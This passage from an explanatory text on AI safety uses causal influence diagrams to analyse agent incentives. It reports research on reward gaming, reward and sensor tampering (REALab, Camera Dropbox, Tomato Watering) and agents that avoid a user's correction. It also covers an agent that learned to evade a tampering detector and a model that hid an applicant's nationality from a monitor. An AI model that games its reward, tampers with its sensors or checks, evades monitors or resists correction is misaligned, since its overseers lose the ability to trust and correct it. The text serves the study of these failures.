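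Applying the four tests to every node other than the prediction and its accuracy gives:

| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Actual grade | yes | no | yes | no |

The row for race shows that the program has nothing to gain from learning an applicant's race but may still have to respond to it. Once the program knows the applicant's school, race adds no useful information. But if the applicant's race had been different, they might have gone to a different school, which would have changed the prediction. A policy is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute in this way would change its decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are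 counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Without that incentive, a predictor can still be unfair, for example if it is badly trained and uses gender, but accuracy does not require unfairness.

Withholding the high school from the program removes the only path from race to the prediction, so it also removes the response incentive. Race then gains value of information, because the program no longer has the school as an input. If a new input correlated with race, an optimal predictor would have reason to use it.

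### The content recommender, with numbers

The second example is the recommender introduced earlier, whose posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. It observes a model of the user's original opinions before choosing posts.

Suppose the user starts out with moderate opinions. Balanced posts leave those opinions alone, and polarising posts make them extreme. The expected number of clicks is:

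| Posts | Clicks with moderate opinions | Clicks with extreme opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 5 | 3 |
| Polarising | 4 | 8 |

Balanced posts earn 5 clicks and polarising posts earn 8, so the optimal policy is to polarise. We can test for a control incentive on opinions by keeping the polarising posts but giving the user the opinions they would have had after balanced ones. Clicks fall from 8 to 4, so the incentive exists. The whole advantage of polarising posts comes from changing the user's opinions, since polarising posts would earn one click fewer than balanced posts if the user stayed moderate.

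The user's original opinions also have a path to clicks and therefore admit value of control. But the recommender cannot change them, so they have no control incentive. The only other node with a control incentive is clicks, which is what the designers wanted.

Whether a control incentive exists depends on the numbers as well as the graph. If balanced posts earned 5 clicks and polarising posts 4 regardless of the user's opinions, there would be no control incentive on opinions, even with the same arrows. If instead the 8 in the table were 4.5, the optimal policy would show balanced posts and leave the user's opinions alone. The control incentive would remain, because balanced posts would earn only 3 clicks from a user with extreme opinions, so the difference in the definition would still not be zero. A control incentive shows that the recommender's influence on opinions matters to its utility,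 even when the best policy is to leave those opinions unchanged.

The proposed redesign rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path then runs from the posts through the changed opinions to the utility. With the first set of numbers, balanced posts now score 5 and polarising posts 4, so balanced posts become the optimal choice. The separate model must not have learned the effect of changed opinions from its own data, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable serves as its proxy. The recommender's diagram can also be read a second way, which belongs in the discussion of ambiguous diagrams.

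### From intervention incentives to control incentives

The 2019 paper defined an "observation incentive" as positive value of information and an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that these two concepts overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensor were irreparably broken. Carey and colleagues introduced control and response incentives to cover only what the agent can influence or react to. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts, but it called the older two by their decision-analysis names, value of information and value of control, and renamed the control incentive the "instrumental control incentive".

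The change affects how one describes particular designs. A question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions might issue a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as forecasting a bankruptcy that the forecast then causes. The counterfactual oracle, a design by Stuart Armstrong, randomly chooses between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns reward for being right. In their 2019 analysis, Everitt and colleagues find an intervention incentive on the state of the world in the second mode, but note that the system has no means of acting on it. By the 2021 definition, neither mode has a control incentive, because the first cuts the link from world to reward and the second cuts the link from answer to world.

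The older concept is still useful because a diagram may be missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues defended intervention incentives on variables outside the agent's reach for this reason, citing the Super Mario bug described earlier. If a diagram has no arrow from the action to the reward function, the reward function has value of control but no control incentive. The designer can use value of control to see which missing arrow would matter most if it turned out to exist.

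### A mark for tampering

In the model with a changeable reward function, the agent's action can affect the later parameter $\Theta_{t+1}$, which in turn affects the later reward. The graph therefore admits a control incentive on the implemented reward function, which is a natural candidate for defining an incentive to tamper with that function. Everitt and colleagues build on the same criterion in the reward tampering paper, where they say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward.

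In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, suppose the best policy flips the rock parameter to $+1$ and ends with one diamond and three rocks in the goal area, for a final observed reward of 4. If the objects stayed where they are but the parameter had the value it would have had without the agent stepping on the special tile, the reward would drop to −2. By the definition, the reward function therefore has a control incentive.

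The same test also comes out positive in a case of gaming. In the earlier example, a programmer typed $+1$ for rocks by mistake. The best policy now avoids the tile, pushes the same objects into the goal area and again receives 4. Stepping on the tile would have corrected the parameter to $-1$, and the same arrangement would then have earned $-2$. Since the definition allows any alternative decision, there is a control incentive on the reward function here too, an incentive to leave the mistake alone. To tell the two cases apart, the modeller has to choose a baseline. Compared with a policy that keeps off the tile, the agent's influence on $\Theta$ is worth 6 points in the first case and nothing in the second.

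An agent can also have a control incentive when its influence is welcome. For example, asking its user a clarifying question may change the agent's reward function and increase its reward. In the reward tampering paper, influence counts as tampering only if it breaks a condition the user was relying on, such as the agent leaving the source code and the training feedback alone. A control incentive on $\Theta_t$ therefore shows where tampering could increase the agent's reward, but the diagram doesn't show whether a particular influence would break such a condition. The absence of a control incentive on $\Theta_t$ rules out tampering as a means to reward within the model.

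Reward-input tampering has a similar mark on the observation parameter $\Theta^O_t$. This parameter needs its own node because the observation itself lies between the action and the reward in any design that relies on a camera. A robot changes the camera image whether it cleans the floor or covers the lens.

### Why gaming has no mark

An agent that games its reward leaves the reward process unchanged, so it gets reward through the path from action to state to reward, as it would by doing the task. The CoastRunners boat changes the state of the game when it circles the lagoon, and would also change it by finishing the race. The state must have a control incentive in both cases, because an agent with no incentive to influence it would not do anything useful.

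Supplying the functions and probabilities does not help by itself, because all four definitions refer only to the agent's utility, which here is the observed reward. For the same reward function, they would give the same results whether it scores the boat wrongly or the designer wanted the boat to circle.

Adding a node for the intended reward $R^*_t$ is also not enough to reveal gaming. In the model from the previous section, $R^*_t$ depends on the state and the intended objective, and no arrow leads from it to the observed reward, so it has no control incentive. This is true even when the implemented reward function is perfect and the two rewards are always equal. The missing incentive therefore can't be a sign of gaming. To find gaming, the modeller has to calculate both rewards for the same policies and check whether they differ.

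### Comparing the two rewards directly

Skalse and colleagues do this without any causal diagram in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

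Otherwise the pair is unhackable, in the sense introduced earlier.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true value is 1 and theirs is 2, so the proxy and the true reward are hackable. Suppose instead that the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean, no set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the two reward functions are unhackable.

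This second result fails once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy reward function and the true one. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90 percent of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true one, so this policy scores lower under the proxy even though the owner prefers it.

The paper proves that this happens very generally. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its visit counts, or how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions rank everything the same way or one of them is constant, a small step in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Such a step always exists within a set of policies that has room to move in every direction, such as the set of all policies or the set of all policies that come close to maximising the proxy. For a finite set of policies, however, useful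 unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is easy to meet, and meeting it does not show that any agent will hack anything. It is also symmetric. A dishwashing robot's reward function counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though training would be very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less demanding standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this standard, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what people usually mean by gaming, but someone has to supply the reference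 policy.

Neither definition distinguishes gaming from tampering, since in the gridworld the flipped parameter and the programmer's typo lead to the same observed and intended rewards. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between it and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. That is correct, but an agent that can rewrite the function may also be able to remove the penalty, and only a model with a path from the action to the function can represent that. Comparing rewards can show that a policy has gone wrong, but the causal model is needed to show whether it did so through the reward process.

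### Removing a path from the optimisation

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) calls the graphical criteria descriptive because they identify the incentives already present in a given graph. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses them for design. It divides the state into a robust part $S$ and a "delicate" part $Z$, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Examples of $Z$ include a user's political opinions and the computer that implements the reward function. The agent is trained to ignore any reward it could gain by changing $Z$, so designers don't have to work out which values of $Z$ are good.

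The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out how $Z$ would develop after it. The agent then scores each possible action $a$ by the utility it would produce if $Z$ developed in that default way:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}, a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that the designer assumes for later steps. The real environment keeps all its arrows, but the modified graph that the agent optimises has no directed path from the agent's action to $Z$. Because the criterion is sound, $Z$ has no control incentive in that graph.

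For the recommender, if balanced posts are the default, the calculation treats the opinion as moderate. Balanced posts then score 5 and polarising posts 4, as in the earlier redesign. If polarising posts were the default, the calculation would treat the opinion as extreme, balanced posts would score 3 and polarising posts 8, and the agent would choose to polarise. Both versions remove the control incentive, so its absence is weak evidence that the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

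Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent does this and collects 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, with "still on the path" as its assumed value, the agent takes the long path. The agent does not try to keep the person where they are, and if they end up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

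An impact measure penalises the agent for changing something. Ward and colleagues point out that a recommender with such a penalty has a reason to stop its users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective differs in giving the recommender no reason to influence those interests in either direction, which Farquhar and colleagues interpret as a lack of intention to use the delicate state. Intention has its own formal definitions, which need separate tests.

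An agent can still change $Z$ by accident, so the method also needs $Z$ to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot generally identify the path-specific effects, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

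The method suits tampering better than gaming, because a designer can remove the path through $\Theta_t$ without removing the task. Gaming uses the path from state to reward, and removing that path would remove the task as well. A designer could split the CoastRunners state into race progress and targets hit, then exclude the path through the targets. This would stop the boat from circling for points, but only a designer who already suspected that exploit would have drawn the targets as a separate node.

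## Checking a design for reward tampering

An agent that can change its implemented reward function gains from doing so only if its objective depends on the change. A designer can therefore redesign what the agent maximises and leave the environment as it is. In a diagram, this means moving the utility nodes and the arrows that lead into them.

In their reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues check several proposed designs. For each one, they draw the decision problem as the agent plans it, look for a directed path from an action through the reward function to a utility node, and list the arrows that must be missing for the result to hold. They state the results as nine claims, five about the reward function and four about its input.

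The test case is a fuller version of the gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The intended task is still to gather diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly gives $+1$ for each rock and $-1$ for each diamond. A user stands on one tile and sets both reward parameters to their intended values when the agent visits it. As before, the agent can also flip a parameter by stepping on its tile. The user relies on the agent not to walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles, and doing either counts as tampering.

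### The standard agent

At time $k$, the standard agent chooses a policy to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last time step. Whichever reward function is in force at a future step scores the state at that step. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ therefore gives the agent a possible reason to change the function, besides the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ that the designer wanted it to use.

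Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The "may" is needed because an agent whose reward function already gave every state the maximum reward would gain nothing by tampering. In the gridworld, tampering does increase the agent's reward, so the optimal standard agent gets both parameters to $+1$ and pushes everything into the goal area.

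### Planning with the current reward function

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was for the agent to judge its plans by the reward function it has now. The objective becomes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

and only a subscript has changed. The agent cannot influence $\Theta_k$, because its value is already settled when the agent acts at time $k$. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

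At the next step, however, the agent will plan with $\Theta_{k+1}$, which may be different. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency (TI), and an agent can plan for it or ignore it.

A TI-considering agent predicts what its later self will really do. Its diagram treats the decision-maker at each step as a separate agent with its own utility nodes. The path

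$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$$

then gives the agent at step 1 a reason to care about the next reward function, where $R^1_3$ is the score that the step-1 function gives to the state at step 3. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep its current reward function for all its later actions and would never see another one. This removes the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ from the diagram it plans with, and no path from $\Theta_2$ to a utility node remains.

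Suppose the gridworld holds one diamond and three rocks. If the agent avoids the user, it can finish with three rocks in the goal area, which its initial reward function scores as 3. If it meets the user, it will later gather the diamond instead, which the initial function scores as $-1$. The TI-considering agent therefore walks around the user. The TI-ignoring agent assumes it will gather the rocks either way, so it expects a score of 3 on both routes and has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects the parameters, and from the next step on the agent plans to gather the diamond.

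The general results need up to three assumptions about the implemented reward function:

- **Private.** The function does not affect the state directly, so there is no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to a later state.
- **Uninformative.** Once the agent knows the current state and action, the reward functions it has seen tell it nothing more about the next state.
- **State-based.** When a reward function scores a time step, the score depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force then.

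Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based.

Preserving the reward function is good only if the function was right to begin with. A TI-considering agent would protect a correct function against accidents, but in the gridworld it protects an incorrect one from the user trying to fix it. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist or seek correction. It is corrected, and ends up gathering diamonds, because the user stands beside its starting tile, where it would walk anyway.

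The TI-ignoring design draws on work on agents that people can safely interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has an off-switch environment in which the agent's route to its goal crosses a tile that stops it half the time, and a button off the direct route disables the interruption. An agent that maximises reward presses the button. Some common learning algorithms may already differ in how they treat interruptions. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Q-learning is therefore indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's action, but Sarsa is not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may likewise be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa TI-considering.

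### Learning what the user intended

A TI-ignoring agent cannot prepare for a correction, even one it has strong reason to expect. Two other designs can prepare for one because they plan with a reward function that the agent cannot influence.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward $R(S_t; \Theta^*)$ and treats whatever the user says or does as data $D_t$ about $\Theta^*$. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, works this way. Such an agent cannot tamper with its reward function, because nothing it does affects $\Theta^*$, but it might still interfere with the data. Every path from the data to a reward runs through one of the agent's own later actions, as in

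$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

so the data can help the agent only by informing what it does. Claim 4 is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This needs counterparts of the three assumptions. The data must not affect the state directly or reveal how states will change, and rewards must not depend on the data.

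The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer fixes a harmless policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and the agent works out which reward function $\tilde\Theta_t$ it would have ended up with under that policy. It then maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state that the agent's real actions produce. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the second copy. Claim 5 is that, under the original three assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

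The table below shows what Everitt and colleagues conclude about each optimal agent in the gridworld. The last column gives the value of the intended reward function for the final arrangement, assuming one diamond and three rocks.

| Agent | Reward function it plans with | What it does | Final intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Whichever is in force at each future step | Sets both parameters to 1 and gathers everything | −2 |
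| Current-RF, TI-considering | The current one | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks | −3 |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | The current one | Neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters, and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from data | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Counterfactual | The one that $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | 1 |

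The TI-considering agent gets the worst result without touching a parameter tile. A monitor that checks only for changes to the reward function would miss this.

The last two rows depend on what the agent already knows. The direct learner goes to the user only if it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. The counterfactual agent must have learned how the user updates the function, so that it can predict what would have happened if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which goes to the user and stays there.

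Claims 4 and 5 are also weaker than claim 3 because they leave the agent with a reason to get more information. That is often welcome, but an agent could learn a lot about its user's preferences by forcefully interrogating the user.

Direct learning also requires a rule for how likely each piece of data would be under each possible $\Theta^*$. The agent cannot learn this rule from experience because it never observes $\Theta^*$, so the designer has to write it. The designer could assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended task, but data that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. A wrong rule may also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent does not need to be given such a rule if it can learn how the reward function changes and those changes work the same way in both copies of the world. But it may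 ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues propose making either kind of learner TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### When an assumption fails

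Each assumption rules out an arrow, so dropping it can bring back a path. If the reward function is not private, as in the earlier case where other players can read the agent's source code, the arrow $\Theta_2 \to S_3$ returns. The agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince the other players that it will cooperate. Being TI-ignoring would not prevent this, because the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ doesn't pass through the agent's later decisions.

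If the reward function is informative, a TI-considering agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could help it predict what will happen next. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to alter it, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions, so claim 3 doesn't need the assumption.

The paper has no example for the state-based assumption, so here is one. Suppose the current reward function gives a bonus at every step where the reward program in force at that step carries a mark of the user's approval. The agent could get the bonus by forging the mark. Because the score depends directly on the future $\Theta_t$, even a TI-ignoring agent has a reason to tamper.

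Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems often won't fully satisfy these conditions, and recommend judging case by case how badly each one fails.

### Protecting the reward function's input

Planning with the current reward function does not protect against false input. An agent that keeps $\Theta_k$ intact can still corrupt the function's input through the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta^O$ describes how the task-relevant facts relate to what the function receives. According to Claim 6, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to do so. In the gridworld with a limited view, the agent collects the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

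If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to tamper with it, because it needs accurate observations to act well. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason, so the agent's overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

One solution is to make the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the problem. The history shows which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far, so the function can reward the agent only while it follows the right one. In the gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and then stopped. However, anyone able to write such a function could usually program the policy directly. A history-based reward also doesn't prevent reward function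 tampering, since the original function can't penalize an agent that has replaced it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a different solution, basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. To plan, an agent may use a predictive model that compresses its history into a belief state $B_t$, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamonds are. The reward function then takes $B_t$ as input instead of the camera image. An agent that has stuck a fake diamond on its lens still has the information that the diamond is fake. Because the agent can later clear its view, training the model to predict future observations encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds.

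An agent can now have a reason to tamper with its predictive model. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another might represent it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the agent switched models but kept its reward function, that function would reward the opposite behaviour, which is another case of time inconsistency. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

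Claim 9 guarantees that the agent has no reason to scramble the code in which it stores its beliefs, but not that the reward function interprets that code correctly. Suppose the function takes a belief state to mean "the diamond is in the goal area" when it really means that the diamond is just outside. The agent can then earn reward by leaving the diamond just outside and holding an accurate belief about it. This is gaming, and it remains possible even after the tampering problem is solved. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts, which is impossible if the agent's observations never reveal whether it has made progress on the task.

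### From objectives to training algorithms

The nine claims apply to online learning, where agents act in the same world in which their rewards are computed. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over to agents trained on data collected beforehand, but don't work out the details. They consider only one fixed task and don't analyse side effects. They also leave misspecification unsolved. For example, if the user in the gridworld never corrected the initial reward function, the TI-ignoring agent would keep gathering rocks without tampering with anything.

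The claims are also about objectives, while engineers write training algorithms. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, point out that it can be hard to tell which objective an algorithm optimises, or whether it optimises one at all. Two versions of one of their algorithms received the same feedback and differed only in a statistical correction, yet converged on different behaviour. An agent designed to be TI-ignoring might therefore turn out not to be, which is one reason to test a design as well as draw its causal diagram.

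*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) was an early platform for such tests. In its 3D worlds, an agent collects apples and has no protected reward channel. A supervising program writes the reward into the world as the distance between two blocks, where the agent reads it. The agent can also pick up the blocks. Moving one falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading as well.

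The researchers measure tampering by comparing the value written with the value read. They acknowledge that this can't separate active tampering from carelessness, since an agent may knock over a block by accident. They therefore recommend comparing each design with a baseline.

Uesato and colleagues ran the main experiments. In one task, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differed by more than 10.

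| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel (baseline) | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, as we would expect from claim 1. When the researchers tested the detector on a standard agent that was new to it, it fired in 98 percent of episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

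The approval agents learned from a rating of how good each action was overall, and maximised only the next rating. They therefore had no reason to walk over to the blocks to raise later ratings. But if collecting apples took them past a block, they grabbed it, because that raised the next rating.

Decoupled approval fixes this by separating what the agent does from what it asks about. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the same policy $\pi$. It carries out $a$, but learns from the supervisor's rating $\delta(s,k)$ of $k$. Suppose that tampering adds the same amount $c$ to every rating, whatever the query. The expected learning update is then

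$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on the query. It equals zero because the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ under the policy is always zero. The agent's action still corrupts the rating, but on average the corruption doesn't push learning towards tampering.

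The argument fails if taking an action raises the rating only when the query is about that same action. Uesato and colleagues say their assumption is too strong for many real settings, including REALab, although the method worked there. The ratings in those experiments also came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which a real supervisor would not have.

### Language models in the gridworlds

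Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the nine environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden performance score, which represents the intended reward. They ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, for 100 episodes per environment. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not describe the task or the reward.

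Only one of the nine environments tests tampering in the sense used here. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes all of them look watered. Using the bucket is reward-input tampering. The highest possible observed score is roughly 55, and the highest possible hidden score is roughly 15.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
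| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as consistent with the models exploiting the observation channel. But the gaps are weak evidence of an incentive to tamper, because the models had not been told what earned reward. A model that moved onto the bucket while exploring would get the same scores.

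In the off-switch environment, the score misled in the other direction. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27, which should mean that it doesn't resist interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the environment stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

The researchers also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the environments. In Boat Race, a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile. They reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. The untrained models showed no such gap, so training on the observed reward produced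 it. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the reward function and its input worked as designed. The four training environments did not include Tomato Watering, and none of the nine environments has a reward function that the agent can modify, so the study does not test claims 1 to 5.

### Shortening the horizon

The approval agents in REALab did not plan ahead to tamper because they looked only one step ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this into a training method for language models and use a causal influence diagram to explain why it should work. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$ the agent maximises only

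$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's foresight, because the agent gets no credit for rewards at later steps.

Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ leads to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

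connects the action to every later reward. In the diagram for MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the decision at step $i$, so the only paths that count run from the action through $s_i$ to one of the two rewards for that step. The paper's theorem is that ordinary training creates a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards, whereas MONA creates one only on $s_i$ and that step's two rewards. The proof uses the path criterion from the previous section, so strictly the graph only admits the incentives that the theorem asserts. The method depends on the absent ones, which the missing paths do rule out.

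The theorem also shows that an agent trained with MONA can still have an incentive to influence $r^A_i$, for instance by misleading a human overseer about where an action will lead. MONA targets only plans in which an early step sets up a later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward for each test the code passed. A separate model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough, so the agent partly controlled how it would be judged. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on hidden tests.

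In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers intervened, in the sense introduced earlier, by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one pair of examples, the ordinary agent described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

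The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld where the agent can tamper with a sensor. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can block the camera's view with one block, then push in both blocks and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. The MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

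These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the hints. In the diagram, approval based on outcomes restores a path from the action through later events to $r^A_i$. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and reported the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

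The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. Removing the incentive for longer exploits doesn't guarantee that they won't occur either. A short-sighted agent can still take the first step of one if that step happens to earn a high immediate reward, and Farquhar and colleagues say they therefore cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of exploit.

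An agent that gets credit only for plans its overseer understands may also be less capable, because it will not learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the gridworld result and then replaced the ideal overseer with approval models learned from data. In small pilot runs, the agents trained with learned approval never blocked the camera to collect the reward twice, but they became much worse at the task.

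## Adding the trained policy's decision rule to the diagram

The incentive results so far describe optimal policies, because the analyst fills the blank decision node in a causal influence diagram with the policy that maximises expected utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still defines an optimal policy this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the utility nodes as the ones "whose values the agent is scored on". But an agent can be scored on one quantity and pursue another, and the diagram has a single node for both.

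Training adjusts a network until it earns high reward, which produces one particular decision rule, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. The rule may be optimal, it may be close to optimal in training but poor elsewhere, or it may serve some other goal that happened to earn reward. A modeller can always write a given rule into the blank decision node, but the diagram must include the rule as a variable to show what it depends on or how training would have changed it.

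### Giving each rule its own node

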